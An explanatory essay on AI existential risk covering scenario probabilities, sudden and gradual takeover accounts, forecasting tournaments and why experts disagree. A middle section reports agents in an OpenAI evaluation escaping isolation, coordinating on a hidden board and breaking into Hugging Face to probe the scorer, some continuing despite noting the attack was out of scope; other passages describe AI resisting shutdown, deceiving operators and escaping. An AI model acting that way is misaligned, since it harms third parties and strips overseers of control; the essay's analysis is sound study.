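Advocates could avoid generalities by telling a detailed story, but each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told. Suppose a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. Even if each step is 90 per cent likely, the total is only about 35 per cent. A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in 2025, has far more than ten steps, so even they should expect events to turn out differently.

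On the other hand, there may be many ways for things to go wrong. If there were 20 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent probability, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. The chance of at least one occurring would be about 18 per cent, even though each is very unlikely on its own.

All these figures are invented, and the second calculation is easy to abuse. If each route had a probability of 0.1 per cent, the total would be only 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent. If the same rare circumstance would set off all 20 and nothing else would set off any, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 per cent instead of 18. Real routes are probably only partly independent, since many of them require AI systems that can act for long periods without supervision.

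People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail, even though each added detail might turn out to be wrong. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its story could come true only if the first one did. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. Similarly, a named laboratory, a date and a stolen password make a story about an AI takeover feel more real, but they also make that particular story less likely.

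The same mistake makes critics' arguments seem stronger than they are, because refuting a vivid story feels like refuting the danger. If a critic shows that one of the 20 routes is impossible, the chance that at least one of the others occurs is still about 17 per cent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seems to have had this in mind when he told the audience of his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that they could cut almost any single thing he said and some risk would remain. A critic does much better to attack something that many routes have in common. For instance, proof that people could always detect a dangerous AI system in time would rule out most of them.

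### Sudden and gradual accounts

Writers describe routes to harm that differ mainly in speed. In the older kind of account, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a single abrupt, large-scale event causes the existential catastrophe. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them switching it off, or to use their bodies as raw material.

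Her alternative is an "accumulative" account, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the 2040 she imagines, fabricated images have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has spread almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable on its own.

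Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure and a fast one. In the slow one, AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces improve their figures by suppressing complaints. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society goes, even as many people get richer. In the fast one, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and these behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Then a war or natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures among automated systems, and people can no longer recover.

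In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI displaces people from the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. The scenario involves no malicious actor, and they argue that it could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

"Gradual" therefore describes how the danger builds up, not necessarily how it ends. Even careful work can confuse the two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But it then describes a chain with no critical event, which runs from the widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive.

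Sudden and gradual accounts are vague about different things. A sudden takeover has a clear ending, but nobody can say how the system would get there, a gap that people try to excuse with the chess argument. The steps in a gradual account are easier to picture, because lobbyists and cost-cutting employers already take some of them, but these accounts don't identify a point of no return. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of her critical thresholds to other research, and Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

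Jedlička also objects that people in the gradual accounts slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes matters worse, never feedback that slows the decline. This is a fair complaint about the emphasis, but Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, which leads their governments to increase it. Christiano describes popular movements for reform, and states that slow down and then fall behind their rivals. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work, and past struggles over technology include both successes and failures.

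### Could anything count against the claim?

To a sceptic, this can look like a way of never losing an argument, because whenever somebody refutes a story, the advocate says it was only an example. Barnett and his co-authors, who run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, which they say the book lacks. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

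Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour in a chatbot is weak evidence about its motives, since its developers trained it to seem friendly. Their critics answer that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because we know much more about why people bake for their colleagues than about what goes on inside a model.

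Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures. They think the best anyone can do is judge how plausible these futures are by examining the assumptions behind them. Advocates can answer the charge that their claims are unfalsifiable by defending a testable assumption, such as that capable systems will evade the people supervising them, instead of saying only that something will go wrong somehow. But an advocate who would not lower their estimate of the risk after years of evidence that supervision works has no good answer to Barnett and his co-authors.

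The deeper dispute is whether the evidence will arrive in time. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and his co-authors expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control only in some circumstances, and people notice and correct problems. They published this prediction in November 2025, and an incident that could test it occurred less than eight months later.

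### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

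Three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of the evaluation organization METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but carried on. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out one agent that refused.

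Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got them. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results.

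There are now dated examples of an AI system breaking out of a test, separate agents cooperating, and staff not stopping them, all of which a sceptic could question before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI repaired the service that the agents had compromised and resumed testing, and within about a day the agents had found another way out. This supports the claim by Barnett and his co-authors that there is an intermediate period, but it is less encouraging about how promptly people correct the problems they notice.

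The incident also fits half of the chess argument. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat on tests, so they could have predicted cheating in general, but they could hardly have predicted an attack on another company to study a check that didn't exist. The other half fits badly, because the agents got past one barrier after another but failed to achieve their goal, having misunderstood the scorer.

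None of this shows that AI systems want power or would try to kill anyone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. By OpenAI's own assessment, the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour. OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. A permanent loss of control would require systems that keep operating while people try hard to stop them, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop the July attack while it was under way.

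The evidence has limits too. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week, and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since proposed that investigators of such incidents also ask whether an agent would have done something more severe under different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without an answer to that question, the July break-in is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a much larger incident.

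## Why do estimates of the probability differ so much, and what are they worth?

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10 per cent. James Fodor, a sceptical researcher, gave 0.0005 per cent for the same date, which is 20,000 times lower. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, but a difference in definitions can hardly explain the gap. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and often quote one without a date or a definition.

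### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate comparison of estimates is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasoning, with prizes for good explanations.

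The organizers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, and they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of others' answers scored highest. This method encourages honest work on the question only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess each other's answers.

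| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that extinction in this sense is very hard to bring about, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent.

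The medians leave out most of the disagreement. The middle half of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Three quarters of the 88 superforecasters said 1 per cent or less, and some of them gave exactly zero. Among those who didn't, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months of argument, neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. This is easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them than if they patiently weigh evidence. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years,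 and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI experts, but that fifth contained only five AI experts. The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores came from predicting one another's answers, which may only mean they belong to a small community that talks about forecasting a lot.

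The newest comparable survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and covers May and June of that year. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Because the survey asked about catastrophe instead of extinction, the comparable 2022 figure is the 12 per cent in the table. Both new figures are lower, even though AI had advanced enormously in between. But the new panel was a different and broader group that also included economists and people from industry, so the lower figures do not show that experts had become less worried.

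### Where the gap comes from

Part of the disagreement is about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3 and 7 per cent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' in the original estimates for 2100, but little more than twice as high in the conditional estimates for 2200. Only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, but the pattern suggests that the two groups disagreed less about whether AGI could kill everyone than about how soon it would arrive and do so.

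Experts and superforecasters disagree less about smaller harms. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

The form of the question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to about 1 in 30 million. The form of the question affects researchers' answers too. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity was 5 per cent. Another group of respondents considered only cases in which this happened because people could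 not control the AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Those cases are included in the first question, so they cannot be more likely than the outcome it describes. At least some of these researchers therefore had no settled probability in mind before they read the question.

Estimates also differ because of who gives them. At a summit for people who work on existential risk, the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent. This is unsurprising, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. People who have decided that the subject isn't worth their time would presumably give lower estimates, but a survey at such a summit doesn't include them.

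Forecasters may also make different assumptions about what people will do to prevent the harm. If astronomers were certain to spot and deflect every large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the asteroid risk without any human response. AI risk has no such baseline, because people build the systems, and making them controllable is part of making them useful. So a forecaster who says 1 per cent may think the technology is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but governments will act in time.

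### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give these estimates no weight. They say a probability has no authority by itself, so forecasters have to show how they arrived at it.

Most risk estimates come from a set of past cases, called the reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Somebody has to decide which drivers count as similar, but reasonable choices might change the answer by only 20 per cent or so. The choice is harder for a country leaving the euro, since the forecaster might look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan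 and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of dust, and it doesn't help estimate the probability of losing control of AGI.

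The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and saw speculation that required no special knowledge. One idea was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers are guesses.

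The critics are right that these estimates lack the kind of foundation that estimates of asteroid risk have, and the experiments with wording support them. But they concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and some parts of the problem are better understood than the whole. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, multiplies the probabilities of separate steps. He gave a 65 per cent chance that building sufficiently capable AI systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to build them, 40 per cent that it would be much harder to build ones that do not seek power than ones that do, and 65 per cent that some would then seek power with very damaging results. The product is about 14 per cent, and two further steps reduce it to 5 per cent. These are still judgements, but a critic can say which one is wrong and by how much.

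### Can a track record help?

People often trust a forecaster who cannot explain a forecast but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record doesn't justify trusting estimates of AI risk either, partly because skill in forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing for them.

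They add a statistical argument about two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who judge events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 per cent chance. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for their scores to show it.

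Forecasting tournaments commonly use one of two scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Call G's floor ε, so ε = 0.01. The forecasters differ only on the 1 per cent of events whose true probability p is below ε. On such an event, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

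p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which is never much more than ε. Averaged over all events, including the 99 per cent on which the two agree, the advantage comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Under the Brier score the advantage on a rare event is (ε − p)², and the average is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003.

Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts varies by about √(0.1/N). For F to come out ahead reliably, this has to be well below F's advantage, which requires roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score. Those figures ignore constant factors. With them included, a 95 per cent chance that F wins takes about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score.

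A tournament can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events if it has all forecasters judge the same events. The critics conclude that nobody can detect such a forecaster, but their calculation has F and G judging different events, and nearly all the luck comes from common events on which they would have agreed. If both judge the same events, their scores on the common ones are identical and cancel out, so about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these concern events with a probability below 1 per cent, and a tournament could ask just those.

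Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecasts were right, the probability of that would be only about 5 per cent. So researchers can test whether people exaggerate the chance of rare events in general, but not whether someone who is accurate about bank failures and earthquakes is also accurate about extinction from AI. This was the objection about elections and aliens, and the case against relying on track records depends on it much more than on the arithmetic.

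Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause among people who work on AI safety. These biases are plausible, but the essay sets aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the ground that those who want restrictions on AI have the burden of proof. That argument is about policy and doesn't help anyone judge whether 3 per cent is too high or too low.

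### Why state a number at all?

Forecasters reply that the alternative to a number is usually a vague phrase, which is worse. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. They had all approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed. Similarly, two people can agree that extinction from AI is a distant possibility when one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in a million.

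The critics' best example of a misleading number also shows why numbers are useful. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently, and remark that hers is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, her audience would not have known that she thought disaster about as likely as rolling a six on a die. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark also implies that they would accept a probability of roughly 0.015 per cent as optimistic.

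Numbers also let readers see when forecasters change their minds. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45 per cent on 28 January 2022 and jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article arguing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters had no obvious reference class to work from, but their probabilities were more useful than confident articles that contradicted one another. However, they could react to satellite images and troop movements, and they learned the answer within weeks. People may revise a p(doom) for 2100 just as often without anyone finding out whether the revisions were improvements.

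### One per cent or five?

Even people who accept the individual estimates have to decide how to combine them. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1 per cent and another says 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean (their sum divided by two) is 5.05 per cent, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 per cent. A newspaper could report either as the average view, though the first is about five times the second.

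The right mean to use depends on what the two estimates represent. Suppose two urns hold 1,000 balls each, with 1 red ball in the first and 100 in the second. Somebody tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a ball from it. The chance of red is 5.05 per cent, which is the arithmetic mean, and anyone who offered odds based on the geometric mean of 1 per cent would lose money in the long run. The arithmetic mean is therefore appropriate if one of the two estimates is correct and we have no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense when both people have tried to measure the same thing and each is likely to be wrong by some factor. Its drawback is that a single forecast of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

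*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Froolow, shows how much depends on this. It collected many people's estimates for each step in a chain like Carlsmith's. A computer repeatedly picked a random estimate for each step and multiplied them together. One low estimate is enough to make the product tiny, so most of the simulated worlds were fairly safe and a few were very dangerous. The geometric mean of the results was a risk below 2 per cent.

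A two-step version shows the critics' objection. Suppose that for each step, half of the people say 10 per cent and half say 90. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying them gives a total risk of 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent, all equally likely. The geometric mean and the median are both 9 per cent, so the risk seems to have shrunk. But the arithmetic mean is 25 per cent, the same as if we average each step first and multiply 50 per cent by 50 per cent. If we do not know which of the four worlds we are in, our chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, so the uncertainty has not reduced the risk.

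Picking the probability of each step independently can understate the risk, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about the others. In the extreme case, where people are equally pessimistic or optimistic about every step, the only possible totals are 1 and 81 per cent, and their arithmetic mean is 41 per cent.

The essay's title alludes to a 2018 paper on why we see no aliens, in which a similar method works well. That paper estimates the chance that ours is the only civilization in the galaxy, which can be substantial even if the average number of civilizations is large. With AI, people want the overall probability of a single event, which includes all the risk from the few dangerous worlds. Froolow's method is still useful for a different purpose. If most of the risk lies in a few kinds of world, it is valuable to find out early whether we live in one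 of them.

The tournament's medians raise the same issue, since a median ignores how extreme the highest answers are. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5 per cent, and the mean was 14.4 per cent. On short-run questions with known answers, the tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. Nobody knows whether that also holds for questions about 2100.

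### Forecasts with answers

Some forecasts about AI can already be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by then. Four concerned AI's results on tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the four tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

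The same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper clean hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group were more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

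Experts underestimated AI again in the institute's later panel. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the forecast implied about two. The problems also change each quarter, and later sets may be harder.

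Misses like these are evidence that many forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it has, which is a reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe somewhat. The conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was about four times as high, and the AI experts' was three times as high. In the 2026 survey, the median chance of catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. These are big changes, but AI experts already differed by more in 2022, when their 75th-percentile estimate was 48 times their 25th. Most of that range must come from different views about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, which programming tests don't measure.

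Accuracy on the short-run questions has not shown who is right about extinction either. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

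## Do people disagree about AI risk, or talk past each other?

Researchers have found that misunderstanding probably explains only a small part of the disagreement about existential risk from AI. It matters more in some other disputes about AI. If vague language caused the dispute about AI risk, people would mostly stop disagreeing once they understood one another. Researchers looked for this pattern by analysing public statements and by asking opponents to work together for weeks on one precisely defined question.

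### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. The podcast is an American interview series whose episodes often run for two or three hours. Two models separately summarized each guest's views and broke them into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. The models also gave each premise one of five labels.

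| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
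| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | about 5% | about 4% |

The percentages are for existential risk, on which the models found 209 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, then removed pairs in which one person argued both sides, which left 9,182. In 82 per cent of these pairs, the models judged that the same speaker could not hold both conclusions.

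The models then looked for premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a root if it did not depend on any other clash. They found at least one clash in 7,477 pairs, and the last two columns of the table cover those pairs. The definitional figures are what remains after subtracting the other four from 100.

On this evidence, people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about what AI systems will do and what would happen as a result. About one in 25 root disagreements is about definitions. The guests mention current facts much more often than they argue about them, so a better description of today's AI systems would settle less than one might hope.

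The results were different for AI companions and other effects on human relationships, where only 26 per cent of the opposed pairs contradicted each other. In the rest, the optimist and the pessimist could both have been right. One guest, Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, said that 80 per cent of conversations with it make users feel better. Another, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, objected to AI in dating because he values real human contact. Huberman could accept Kuyda's figure without changing his mind. Koçak and colleagues call this topic "S-risk", for social risk, but in writing about the long-term future the term usually means a risk of suffering on a vast scale.

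### What the models could have missed

Across all topics, the guests left 39.7 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 5 per cent of their forecasts. The models filled in missing premises by inferring what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. This method works for a missing step, but it works badly when speakers use the same word in different senses, because each speaker's argument may make sense on its own.

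One guest might say AGI will arrive within five years, meaning a system that passes exams, while another says it is decades away, meaning a machine that outdoes every scientist. The models count a clash only if two people make incompatible claims about the same proposition. If the models detect the two meanings but neither argument contains a definition, the pair may drop out of the count. If they don't detect them, they record a disagreement about a forecast. Either way, the definitional row misses a confusion over words, so the true share is probably higher than 4 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

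The paper's main example compares the arguments of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of current AI methods, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that permanent control of superintelligence cannot be guaranteed. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, including three root clashes.

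The first root disagreement is about a forecast. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage, starting with systems as smart as a cat. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, rewrite themselves and deal with malicious people. The models traced four smaller disagreements to this one, such as whether engineers can build in a rule to obey humans. The second root disagreement is causal. LeCun thinks many developers will build AI at once, so good systems can be used against any that go rogue, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance after an existential failure. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether we can learn anything about existential failures from the history of countermeasures to new technology. The second and third look more like one question than two, because in both LeCun's argument conflicts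 with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential failure allows no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about three researchable questions. This is a useful reduction of two long interviews, but the two men's conclusions may not contradict each other, because LeCun seems to mean good enough control and Yampolskiy perfect control. Someone could believe both that AI risk is manageable and that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, just as most people consider the risk of flying manageable even though no airline can guarantee that none of its aircraft will ever crash.

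The two men would still disagree after separating the two standards, because of Yampolskiy's premise about second chances. Suppose control has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one failure over a century is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. That is bad but tolerable if people can recover from each failure, and intolerable if the first failure is final. So the two men talk past each other about what control means, but they also have a deeper disagreement about whether people could recover from losing it.

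A second pair shows another kind of disagreement that the five labels don't capture well. The investor Marc Andreessen said arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore speculation. Yudkowsky described a system that deceives its operators, finds security flaws and escapes to computers where nobody is watching it. The models classified the roots of the disagreement as factual and causal, but Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the two men partly disagree about what counts as evidence, a disagreement that more facts would not do much to resolve.

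Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They accepted 196 and found none that were invented. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students did not check the later steps, in which the models identified which arguments conflict and why. The sample of interviewees is also narrow, because one interviewer chose whom to invite.

### Eight weeks of argument

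A more direct test is to fix the definition, make sure both sides understand each other, and see whether they still disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on such a test, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

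The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts from the 2022 tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls.

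The question was precise. It covered existential catastrophes caused by AI and beginning before 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
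|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The small change in estimates was partly a response to events rather than argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

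The participants seem to have understood each other. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Both groups wrote that the sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both wrote that the concerned group thinks that nobody knows how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend and that competition makes developers careless. One sceptic, imitating the other side, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Some participants still felt misunderstood, and the researchers acknowledge that being able to summarize an argument may be a shallow form of understanding. But if simple confusion had been the main problem, 80 hours should have helped more than it did.

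The definition did matter when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Both groups also thought AI would very likely surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

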